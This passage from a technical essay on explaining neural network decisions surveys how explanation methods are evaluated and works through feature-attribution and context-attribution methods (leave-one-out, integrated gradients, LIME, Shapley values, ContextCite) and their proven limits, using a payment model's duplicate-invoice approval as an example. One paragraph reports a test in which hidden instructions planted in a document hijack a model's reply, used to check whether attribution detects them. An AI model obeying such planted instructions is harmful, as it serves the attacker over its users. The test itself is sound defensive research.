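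This figure is a minimum, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The narrower search required a word such as "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview". "Study" was not on the list, so an abstract that mentioned only "a user study with 40 participants" would not have matched. Suh and colleagues reply that even if their search had missed nine out of ten human studies, the true share would be only 7%, but they don't estimate how many it missed. They also acknowledge that the 18,254 papers include scientific work that uses explanations to make discoveries, which may not need a test with users.

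Of the 128 studies that Suh and colleagues read, thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. In many, the researchers just asked participants whether they thought the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously worse explanation. Both approaches measure only plausibility. Suh and colleagues also cite two smaller surveys, in which Miller and colleagues found no empirical tests in 23 papers from a 2017 workshop, and Wells and Bednarz found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers on systems that learn by trial and error.

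Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal and argue that nobody can call it a success until someone confirms that the recipient understood it. Nauta and colleagues, however, report that other researchers worry that user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over ones that describe the network better. The payment company needs explanations that people understand and that describe the network accurately.

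The most recent count, in *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026), covers 617 papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, answered 20 yes-or-no questions about what each paper claimed. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% claimed a user study. Only 11% claimed to formally define interpretability or explainability, so Lipton's complaint still applies.

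To check the language model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it on 88%, or 22 of them. With so few, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 97%. This matters most for the small percentages. If the model wrongly reported a user study in just 5% of the papers that had none, those mistakes would account for almost half of the 11%. (A user study is easy to recognise, so the error there may well be smaller.)

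The 56% also needs care because it includes any paper whose authors claim to have run a test of faithfulness, whatever the result and however good the test. Researchers have proposed several such tests, and Moshkovitz and colleagues note that a method can pass some and fail others because the tests measure different things.

### Why the percentages are not a trend

The table shows why it would be a mistake to put these figures in order of publication and conclude that testing rose sharply after 2018, almost vanished by 2025 and partly recovered a year later.

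| Survey | Papers in the count | What the percentage counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adadi and Berrada, as Nauta and colleagues report it | 381 papers from several databases, 2004–2018 | Papers that evaluated their method and quantified its relevance | 5% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 papers introducing a method, from twelve conferences, 2014–2020 | Papers with a user study in the main text | 22% |
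| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 papers in Scopus | Human studies found among 253 papers with certain phrases in the title or abstract | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 papers from three conferences, 2023–2024 | Papers that claim a user study, according to a language model | 11% |

The choice of conferences could explain much of the gap between even the two most similar figures, 22% and 11%, so the gap doesn't show that user studies became half as common. Nauta and colleagues covered conferences on vision, language and web search as well as machine learning, and those fields may have different habits. In 2025, Moshkovitz and colleagues asked the same questions about much smaller sets of papers from a vision conference and a language conference, and found that about 19% of the vision papers and 20% of the language papers claimed a user study.

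Nauta and colleagues compare their results with the earlier 5%, and with a survey by Nunes and Jannach in which 21% of 190 studies had any evaluation beyond toy examples. They infer that evaluation has become more extensive, but acknowledge that their choice of conferences may have contributed to the difference. Their year-by-year figures are better evidence because they come from the same conferences and follow the same rules. Between 2016 and 2020, the share of papers with only anecdotal evidence tended to fall and the share with measurements rose slightly, while the share with user studies stayed at around 20%.

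Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should put definitions and evaluation ahead of new methods. They consider the objection that deep learning advanced through trial and error, with theory following later, but reply that anyone could see when a new network predicted better than the old one, whereas explanation methods have no comparable signal of progress. That seems right as long as many authors measure only whether explanations look sensible, because a method could improve on that measure while becoming less faithful.

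### What users of the methods check

Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Their results cover 34 respondents, excluding nine who had used only interpretable models. They describe the group as researchers and practitioners, but 24 of the 34 worked in universities and six in industry, so the results provide little evidence about how companies use these methods.

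Feature attribution was the most popular approach. Its 24 users named 16 techniques. Respondents could give several reasons for their choice of method. Eighteen cited ease of use or good documentation and 16 cited popularity, but only 10 cited rigorous research and testing. Most respondents, 26 in all, said the method had helped them moderately or significantly. The researchers caution that satisfied users may have been more willing to answer, and that earlier work found data scientists were enthusiastic about explanations they had misunderstood.

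Fifteen of the 34 respondents (44%) said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. Eight had not checked correctness, and five of them assumed the explanations were correct because the explanations matched their expectations. The most common check, which 15 respondents used, was to compare the explanations with expert knowledge. This tests plausibility, so an expert may reject a faithful explanation of a model that reasons badly.

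## Explaining a decision by changing the input

Most methods of feature attribution, the approach that most of those respondents used, are based on changing part of the input, running the model again and comparing the outputs. The methods differ in which changes they make and how they combine the results, so the same sentence in an invoice can get a score of one half from one method and zero from another.

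A small formula is enough to work through every method by hand. Let $x_1$ be 1 if the third call's context states that the supplier is trusted and 0 if it doesn't, and let $x_2$ do the same for the statement that the payment is urgent. Suppose that either statement is enough to make the call approve the duplicate. The output is then

$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$$

where 1 means approval and 0 means rejection. The last term keeps two reasons from adding up to 2. The real context contained both statements, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. Many methods also need a baseline, a reference input to compare with the real one. The natural baseline here is (0, 0), the same context without either statement, which gives an output of 0.

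### Removing one part, or changing it slightly

Leave-one-out removes one part of the input, keeps everything else the same and records how far the output falls:

$$s_i=f(x)-f(x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without part $i$. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes a version for images, which covers one region of a picture at a time and measures the effect on the classifier's output. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies the idea to words and phrases, and also to units inside the network. It pays attention to removals that improve a decision as well, because they reveal what the model should have ignored.

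In the invoice example, removing only the statement about trust gives a difference of $f(1,1)-f(0,1)=1-1=0$, and removing only the one about urgency also gives 0. An engineer who tried either deletion alone would see that the call still approves the invoice and might conclude that the deleted statement was irrelevant. But the call rejects the invoice when both statements are removed.

Gradient saliency considers a very small change to each part of the input instead of removing the part. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) uses it to highlight the pixels that matter to an image classifier. Each part's score is the partial derivative of the output at the real input, $\partial f/\partial x_i$, with all other parts held fixed. The method needs no baseline, and one backward pass through the network produces every score. A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, so for language models researchers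 take the gradient with respect to each token's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network.

In the example, $\partial f/\partial x_1=1-x_2$, which is 0 at (1, 1), and the score for urgency is 0 by the same calculation. When one reason is fully present, the output is already at its maximum, so weakening the other reason has no effect.

### Adding up gradients from a baseline

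Integrated gradients, the method of *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), avoids this problem by also measuring gradients before the output reaches its ceiling. It starts at a baseline $x'$, moves in a straight line to the real input $x$ and adds up the gradients on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the fraction of the distance covered. In the invoice example the line runs through the points $(\alpha,\alpha)$, where the gradient for trust is $1-\alpha$. This gradient falls steadily from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the real input, so its integral is 1/2, and urgency gets 1/2 by the same calculation. The two scores add up to 1, which equals $f(x)-f(x')$. This property, called completeness, holds for any differentiable function, so a user can read the scores as shares of the difference between the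 two outputs.

The shares depend on the baseline. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" suggests a black image for pictures and an embedding of zeros for text, and notes that most networks have a baseline with an output near zero. Because of the factor $x_i-x'_i$, any part of the input that matches the baseline gets a score of zero. With a black baseline, black pixels get no credit, even in a picture of a black cat. With text, most points on the line between the baseline and the input are embeddings that correspond to no word, but the network's behaviour there still counts towards the score.

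### Fitting a simple formula around one case

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains one prediction with a simple model fitted to the cases around it. For text, LIME switches parts of the input off at random, runs the original model on each altered version $z$ and fits a linear formula to the outputs by minimising

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\big(f(z)-b-w\cdot z\big)^2$$

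plus a penalty that keeps the number of nonzero weights small. The fitted weight $w_i$ is the score for part $i$, and $\pi(z)$ gives more influence to versions that are closer to the real input.

This example leaves out the penalty and counts all four versions of the invoice context equally. Their outputs are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The average output is 1 when the statement about trust is present and 1/2 when it is absent, so its weight is 1/2. The weight for urgency is also 1/2, and the constant $b$ is 1/4. This formula is off by 1/4 in every case, and its prediction for the real input is 1.25, which is above the maximum of $f$. No linear formula fits all four cases exactly, because the effect of each statement depends on whether the other is present.

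LIME's answer depends on its weighting. Suppose each missing statement multiplies a version's influence by $r$. Both scores are then $r/(1+r)$, which is 1/2 when $r=1$, about 0.09 when $r=0.1$ and close to 0 when $r$ is tiny. LIME can therefore agree with integrated gradients or with leave-one-out, depending on a setting the user chooses. Two runs with the same settings can also differ, because LIME samples the altered versions at random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns users not to overlook the several sources of uncertainty in fitting a LIME explanation.

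### Sharing out the credit

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. To apply them to an input with $d$ parts, one starts from the baseline and adds the parts one at a time in a random order. The score for part $i$ is the average change in output when it arrives, over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

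The sum runs over every set $S$ of other parts, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before $i$. The invoice's two parts can be added in only two orders. Trust raises the output from 0 to 1 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes after urgency, so its average contribution is 1/2. Urgency also gets 1/2.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP on these values. Exact calculation soon becomes impossible, because 20 sentences already have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates the values by running LIME with a particular weighting, which Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, write as

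$$\pi(v)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|v|}\,|v|\,(d-|v|)}$$

for a version $v$ with $|v|$ parts present. The denominator is zero for the full input and for the baseline, so both get infinite weight and the fitted formula has to match them exactly. For the invoice, this forces $b=0$ and makes the two scores add up to 1, and the remaining two cases then split the credit equally.

Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores in their class has certain desirable properties. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), integrated gradients is also the only method that satisfies certain axioms. Both claims can be true because the requirements differ, and Shapley values and integrated gradients can give different scores. For $f=x_1^2x_2$, with the same input and baseline as before, Shapley values are 1/2 each, while integrated gradients gives 2/3 to $x_1$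 and 1/3 to $x_2$. The scores differ because the Shapley calculation uses only the cases where each part is fully present or absent, while the path for integrated gradients also passes through intermediate values.

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

A counterfactual explanation gives no scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed it during the debate over the European Union's data protection law. It describes the closest input that would have led to a different decision:

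$$x^*=\arg\min_{z}\; d(x,z)\quad\text{such that}\quad f(z)=y'$$

where $y'$ is the other outcome and $d$ measures how far the altered input $z$ is from the real one. If $d$ counts the statements removed from the invoice context, a single removal isn't enough, since (0, 1) and (1, 0) both lead to approval. Both statements must go. The explanation is that the call would have rejected the invoice if its context had mentioned neither trust nor urgency.

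This kind of explanation suits the accountant who asked why the call approved the invoice instead of rejecting it. Wachter and colleagues discuss three uses for it: understanding a decision, contesting it and getting a different decision in future. Instead of a baseline, the method needs a target outcome, a measure of distance and a list of permitted changes. A poor choice can produce a true but useless explanation. For example, the closest image that a classifier labels differently may differ from the original only by a pattern too faint to see.

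### Why the scores disagree

The table adds a second case, in which the call approves the duplicate only if both statements are present, so $f=x_1x_2$. Each pair gives the scores for trust and urgency.

| Method | What it compares | Either statement suffices | Both are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | The real input with and without one statement | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Gradient | The real input and a tiny change to it | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
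| Integrated gradients | All points on a line from the baseline | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Linear fit, equal weights | All four combinations | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley values | All orders of adding the statements | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Counterfactual | The real input and the closest rejected one | Remove both | Remove either |

These results are all valid because they measure different things. The leave-one-out score shows whether removing one statement would have changed the approval, while the Shapley value gives each statement a share of the difference between having both statements and having neither.

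The equal scores in the last two columns are a bigger problem for the company. Deleting remarks about urgency would prevent this kind of error if both statements are necessary, but would do nothing if either is enough. Integrated gradients, the equal-weight fit and Shapley values give each statement one half in both cases, so the company can't use them to predict which repair will work. Leave-one-out distinguishes the two cases, but its zeros are easy to misread as "irrelevant". With two statements, the best explanation is probably the list of all four outputs. That doesn't scale, since even testing every pair among 50 sentences takes 1,225 runs.

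Changing the baseline can reduce both scores to zero. If the company compares the real invoice with an urgent one from an unknown supplier, the baseline is (0, 1), and its output is already 1. That leaves no difference to divide between the two statements, so both get zero. The model's output may also differ greatly depending on whether a statement is deleted or replaced. Deleting "the supplier is trusted" tests the absence of that information, while replacing it with "the supplier is new" tests the effect of contrary information.

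### From one number to a written answer

Applying these methods to a language model is called context attribution. It requires some further choices, because the model's context can run to thousands of tokens and its output is text.

One is the unit to remove. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mainly use sentences. When they tried single words, their scores predicted the effects of removal less well, possibly because an answer depends on many words at once and words depend on each other more than sentences do. Larger units can save work. In *AttriBoT*, Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) found that the effect of removing a whole paragraph was almost the same as the sum of the effects of removing each of its sentences separately, with a correlation of 0.97. This would fail for the invoice, where removing the two statements separately has a total effect of 0 but removing them together has an effect of 1.

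Another choice is how to score a long answer. If the model simply wrote a new reply after each removal, random sampling would change the wording even when the removal made no difference. Most researchers instead keep the original reply $R$ and calculate how probable the model finds it with the altered context. For a query $Q$, a context $C$ and a removed source $s_i$, Liu and colleagues define the leave-one-out score as

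$$\tau_i=\log p(R\mid Q,C)-\log p(R\mid Q,C\setminus\{s_i\})$$

where the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same device of forcing the original tokens and reading off their log-probabilities. Since the reply is already known, one forward pass is enough to score all of it. If a removal cuts the probability of "approve" from 0.73 to 0.10, the score is about 2.

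This measures the exact wording, so a removal can score highly because the model would have phrased the same decision differently. The company can avoid that by scoring only the word "approve". Cohen-Wang and colleagues allow this, but the calculation then keeps the earlier part of the reply fixed. In their example, the reply is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The second sentence may get no sources, because the model can work out the age from the first. Similarly, if the payment model had written "the supplier is trusted and the matter is urgent" before "approve", those words would remain after the company deleted both statements from the context, and the probability of "approve" might hardly fall.

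*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) defines influence by the final answer, which is closer to the word's ordinary meaning. Information is influential if the model gives the answer that information supports when it is present, but rarely gives that answer when it is absent. Under this definition, neither statement in the invoice was influential, which matches the leave-one-out result.

Removal can also produce prompts that no one would write. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie, so it changes one fact as well as deleting another. One alternative is to keep the text and block the network's attention to it, but this may also put the network in a state that never occurs in ordinary use. With either method, the output may change partly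 because the prompt or the network's state is unusual.

### How ContextCite works and how well it predicts

Leave-one-out needs one forward pass for the full context and another for each source, so a context of 98 sentences takes 99. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, needed 32 on a context of that size. It makes 32 altered contexts, keeping or dropping each sentence with probability 1/2, and calculates the probability $p$ of the original reply for each. It converts each $p$ to $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which has no upper or lower limit, so it suits a linear formula better. Finally, it fits the formula using LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights and sets most of them to zero. The remaining weights are the sentences' scores.

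Ordinary regression could not determine 98 weights from 32 measurements, so ContextCite relies on most sentences having no effect on any given statement. If only $k$ out of $d$ sentences matter, the number of altered contexts it needs grows roughly as $k\log d$, so doubling the length of the context requires few more. The method is essentially LIME with every altered context weighted equally, so it describes how the model behaves across partial contexts in general, not just those close to the real one.

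The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers remove random sets of sentences, predict the effect of each removal by adding up the removed sentences' scores, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. A value of 1 means that the scores put all the removals in the right order. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) reports this measure for four methods on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using two sets of questions, TyDi QA and HotpotQA, and a set of news articles to summarise, CNN/Daily Mail.

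| Method | TyDi QA | HotpotQA | CNN/Daily Mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| AttriBoT, fast leave-one-out | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| TracLLM, a search for long contexts | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| TokenShapley, Shapley-style scores for tokens | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.26 |

Trinh and colleagues point out that the test favours ContextCite, because it measures how well a method predicts the effects of random removals, and ContextCite fits its weights to random removals. A different test removes only the highest-scoring source and measures how far the log-probability of the reply falls. AttriBoT did much better than ContextCite on this test for all three datasets on Qwen3-8B, another open model, but the test favours AttriBoT because leave-one-out measures almost exactly that fall. Both tests show that the scores predict the effects of removing sources, which is useful, but neither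 shows that removal was the right thing to measure.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on a task where the cause was known. They planted hidden instructions in a document to take over the model's reply, then checked whether ContextCite gave those instructions the highest score. They report a success rate above 95% in the main text, but their detailed results range from 85% to about 99%, depending on the model and the type of attack. A hijacked reply usually has one dominant cause, so this case is easier than the invoice. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect their linear formula to do worse when several sources contain the same information, because the reply changes only when all of them are removed. They recommend setting aside a few altered contexts to check the formula's predictions before trusting its scores.

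They also improved answers to questions by rerunning the model with only the highest-scoring sentences. This helps when the model found the right sentences but irrelevant material distracted it. Doing this for the duplicate invoice would be a bad idea, because the highest-scoring sentences for "approve" would probably be the ones about trust and urgency, and the shortened context would leave out the record of the earlier payment.

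### Cheaper scores and longer contexts

Cohen-Wang and colleagues estimate that ContextCite takes 32 times as much computation as generating the reply, though the passes can run in parallel. Much of the later work tries to reduce this. AttriBoT speeds up leave-one-out in several ways. A language model processes text from left to right, so its calculations for the text before a removed sentence can be reused, which made leave-one-out about 1.6 times faster. AttriBoT can also remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only in the paragraphs that mattered. The biggest speedup comes from calculating the scores with a smaller model of the same family. Scores from a model with 8 billion weights correlated at 0.94 with those from a model with 70 billion, and scores from a model with 1 billion correlated at 0.88. Combinations of these techniques were more than 300 times faster than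 exact leave-one-out.

That is attractive for checking thousands of ordinary replies, but risky for investigating one bad decision. The company wants to know why its own model approved the duplicate, and a smaller model might not share that fault. A high correlation over many sentences is weak evidence about the unusual case that started the investigation.

Other methods use earlier results to choose what to remove next. In *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization*, Pan, Murugesan and colleagues (2025) choose combinations of segments this way, and report up to 30% fewer model queries with attributions at least as good as those of existing methods. *TracLLM* (2025), which also guides its search this way, combines scores from several methods to reduce noise.

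Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, do most of the work in advance. Each layer of a language model has several attention heads, which are separate mechanisms for moving information between positions in the text. Their method, AT2, gives a source $s$ the score

$$w(s)=\sum_{\ell,h}\theta_{\ell h}\,A_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to the source while the model writes the reply. The coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ say how far to rely on each head. AT2 learns them from 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, or about 64,000 forward passes. After that, scoring a new reply takes less than half the time of a single pass.

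AT2 predicted the effects of removals about as well as a separate formula fitted to many removals for each reply. Averaging attention over all heads worked far less well, especially on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model. Attention weights can therefore be useful evidence, but only after removal experiments have shown which heads to rely on. The researchers also used AT2 to trace a final answer back to sentences in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. That could help with the payment model's reply, where the word "approve" may depend more on the preceding text than on the context.

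Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, offer a guarantee. Their algorithm estimates the leave-one-out result for every token to within an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with 99% probability, using a number of model evaluations proportional to

$$\frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}$$

Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of evaluations, but a longer prompt doesn't require more. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do better by more than a constant factor. The guarantee assumes stability, which means that when the output is written as a series in the amounts by which each token is suppressed, the higher-order terms shrink quickly. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model. Each evaluation involves derivatives inside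 the network, so a company that can only send prompts and receive replies cannot use the method.

Conversations between agents and users remain difficult to explain this way. *Tokengeist* (2026) applied ContextCite to conversations with a median of 77 sentences, using 64 altered contexts for each. With fewer measurements than sentences, the fit returned only a few nonzero weights. That suits a reply that depends on two or three sentences, but probably misses sources when a decision builds up over many turns. *Tokengeist* also applied the scoring recursively, tracing a reply to earlier turns and then tracing those turns back in the same way. This improved results on every measure for all four models tested.

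### What the model already knows

A passage in the context can also repeat a fact the model learned in training. In the invoice formula, let $x_1$ now stand for the passage and $x_2$ for the same fact in the model's weights. Deleting text can't remove the fact from the weights, so $x_2$ is always 1 and the output is 1 with or without the passage. Every method that works by removing text will therefore give the passage a score of zero, including the methods that split the credit equally earlier.

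Trinh and colleagues tested this by training three open models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, so they knew which facts they had added. Each of their 1,987 questions came with three passages from those documents and three from documents the models had not seen. They compared each method's ranking of the passages before and after the extra training. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings, agreement was only 0.34 to 0.56. They then adapted the methods to label each passage as new or already known. The best result was 52% correct, compared with 50% for guessing.

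They call the scores unfaithful, which seems too strong. If the model would have given the same answer without a passage, the answer didn't depend on that passage, and a score of zero is correct. Cohen-Wang and colleagues describe the same behaviour as merely unintuitive, because ContextCite identifies text that led to a statement, not text that supports it. The danger is reading zero as "irrelevant" and discarding a passage that someone needs to check the answer.

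Removing text also can't show whether the model used the context or its memory when both were available. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) investigated this with probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. When either source would have been enough, the probe attributed 87.1% of the answers to the context, though a probe can be wrong about what the network used.

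### Dependence on the input and the steps between

Changing the input can show that a call's answer depended on something, and careful edits can show more than deletions. Suppose the company keeps the statements about trust and urgency but changes one digit of the invoice number in the record of the earlier payment, so that the invoice is no longer a duplicate. If the probability of "approve" rises from 0.73 to 0.99, the match must have counted against approval, and the other statements outweighed it. If the probability stays at 0.73, the match had no effect on the answer. The network may never have compared the numbers, or it may have compared them and then lost the result in a later layer. This experiment can't distinguish the two cases because their outputs are the same.

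Many attribution methods ignore a network's internal computation by design. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) lists implementation invariance among the common requirements for attribution, meaning that scores may depend only on which outputs go with which inputs, not on how the network computes them. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy this requirement, but layer-wise relevance propagation doesn't, so it can give different scores for two networks whose outputs match on every input.

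The requirement makes sense for someone who wants to know what an answer depended on. But the formula for the invoice can also be written as

$$x_1+x_2-x_1x_2=1-(1-x_1)(1-x_2)$$

A network that followed the left side would add up the reasons for approval and subtract the overlap. One that followed the right side would check whether both reasons were missing and approve the invoice unless both were. An engineer would have to repair these two networks in different places, but every method in the table above gives identical results for both.

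## What has been proved about the limits of explanations

Each version of that formula can serve as the plan for a small network. The second version amounts to "not (not $x_1$ and not $x_2$)". With $r$ for the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, the counting network and the negating network are

$$f_{\text{count}}=x_1+x_2-r(x_1+x_2-1)$$

$$f_{\text{negate}}=1-r\big((1-x_1)+(1-x_2)-1\big)$$

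Both return 0 when neither statement is present and 1 otherwise, and they also agree on every pair of values between 0 and 1.

Any method that only sends inputs to a network and reads the outputs must explain these two networks in the same way. Its first query is the same for both, because it has no information yet, and both return the same answer. Each later query can depend only on the answers so far, so the later queries and answers are also the same. The method therefore ends with the same record for both networks and must produce the same explanation. If it uses random numbers, it produces each explanation with the same probability for both. Gradients don't help, because functions that agree throughout a region have the same slopes there.

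An engineer with access to the internals could easily tell the networks apart. Each has one unit that applies $r$. Setting that unit to zero in the counting network changes the output for two statements from 1 to 2 and doesn't change the other answers. The same edit makes the negating network approve everything. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* treats such differences as unimportant, which is reasonable if nobody plans to repair the model.

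The argument applies only when outputs match exactly on every input. Two separately trained networks will usually differ on some input, and querying them on that input would distinguish them. But the company has one network and wants to know which of the possible mechanisms it uses, and queries can't distinguish mechanisms that would produce the same output on every input.

### When feature scores are no better than guessing

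Some methods can also fail at questions about the outputs themselves. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider someone who wants to know how a model's output changes when one feature of a real input changes slightly, such as whether a slightly larger amount on a $1,000 invoice would make approval more or less likely. The person sees only the attribution scores and may use any rule to turn them into an answer.

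The theorem assumes that the scores are complete and linear, as those of SHAP and integrated gradients are. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, as ReLU networks of moderate size can. The feature must vary continuously, and the baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood of interest.

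Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models whose output rises, that the rule answers "rises", and let sensitivity be the same for "falls". Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

A coin toss that ignores the model achieves equality, with one half for each.

Two invented models that depend only on the invoice amount show why. The baseline is an amount of zero, and the real input is a $1,000 invoice. In one model, the approval probability rises steadily from 0.2 at zero through 0.7 at $1,000. In the other, it climbs from 0.2 at zero to 0.9 at $800, then falls through 0.7 at $1,000. Completeness requires the amount's score to be $0.7-0.2=0.5$ in both models, so no rule based only on the score can determine whether a larger amount would raise the approval probability. The general proof constructs such a pair for any two local behaviours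 by changing the function away from the real input until both models have the same score.

This worst-case result shows that SHAP scores come with no guarantee unless the user knows more about the model, not that they give the wrong direction half the time for a particular network. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and changed single features by up to 10% of their range. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments, at predicting the direction of change and at finding features that had a large effect. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method clearly beat guessing on the images.

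Gradients are guaranteed to predict the effect of a sufficiently small change correctly, but they don't reveal much beyond that. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) call an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model might be computing. They proved that gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any differentiable function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. For instance, functions with the same slope at one point can do almost anything a short distance away. They also derived conditions that make explanations informative, which in practice means ruling out some of the more erratic functions in advance.

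*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns rankings of features that carry nearly the same information. Two equally accurate models may each rely on a different one of two such features. A faithful ranking must then put a different feature first for each model, while a stable ranking must give both models the same order, so no ranking that orders every pair of features can be both faithful and stable. Averaging the scores over many models restores stability by leaving similar features tied. That would be useful for learning about the data, but the payment company needs to explain the model that made the mistake, and an average over other models could hide that model's fault.

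### Shapley values and irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, compared Shapley values with a logical standard for whether a feature is relevant to a decision. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason. A sufficient reason is a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever values the other features take, and which loses that guarantee if any feature is removed.

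The main example has four inputs, each 0 or 1. It works like an alarm that sounds when a mute switch is off and exactly one of three sensors is active. With the switch off and no sensor active, the alarm is silent. It would also be silent with the switch on, so the switch is irrelevant, yet it gets the largest Shapley value, 0.17, while each sensor gets −0.12. The calculation averages the output over every possible value of the unknown inputs. When the sensors are unknown, learning that the switch is off raises the chance of an alarm from 3/16 to 3/8, and the switch gets credit for that increase.

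Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 functions of four binary features that don't always return the same answer. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input. Each function has 16 possible inputs, and this happened in about 10% of all function-input pairs. An irrelevant feature had the highest score in only 0.2% of pairs. These figures weight all functions equally, but training may make some kinds far more common than others. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such functions exist for any number of variables, but leaves their frequency to later research.

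Critics might object that the outputs in these examples are class labels, which the calculation treats as numbers. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) addresses this objection with models whose outputs are actual numbers. The table shows one version of the paper's simplest example.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5 |
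| 0 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), $x_1$ alone guarantees the output of 1, so $x_2$ is irrelevant. The average output is 0 with nothing fixed, 1 with $x_1$ fixed, 2 with $x_2$ fixed and 1 with both fixed. Fixing $x_1$ therefore raises the average by 1 if it is fixed first and lowers it by 1 if it is fixed after $x_2$, which gives $x_1$ a Shapley value of 0. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is 1. Using (0, 0) as a single baseline instead of averaging gives $x_1$ a value of 2 and $x_2$ a value of 4, so the irrelevant feature still ranks higher. Létoffé and colleagues found the same problem in smooth functions and in functions with a limit on how fast their output can change.

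Marques-Silva and Huang call Shapley values for explanation fundamentally flawed. Later work by critics of the scores, including *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), traces the fault to the characteristic function, the rule that assigns a value to each set of known features. A different rule could give a set the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 otherwise. In the table, $x_1$ would then have a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0. *Null importance* (2026) argues that the meaning of a zero score depends entirely on the choice of rule. The usual scores are correct averages, but users can easily be wrong if they read them as showing what mattered to one decision.

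### How hard it is to find a guaranteed reason

Sufficient reasons would distinguish the two invoice cases that receive the same Shapley values. If either statement alone is enough for approval, trust and urgency are separate sufficient reasons, but if approval requires both, together they form one.

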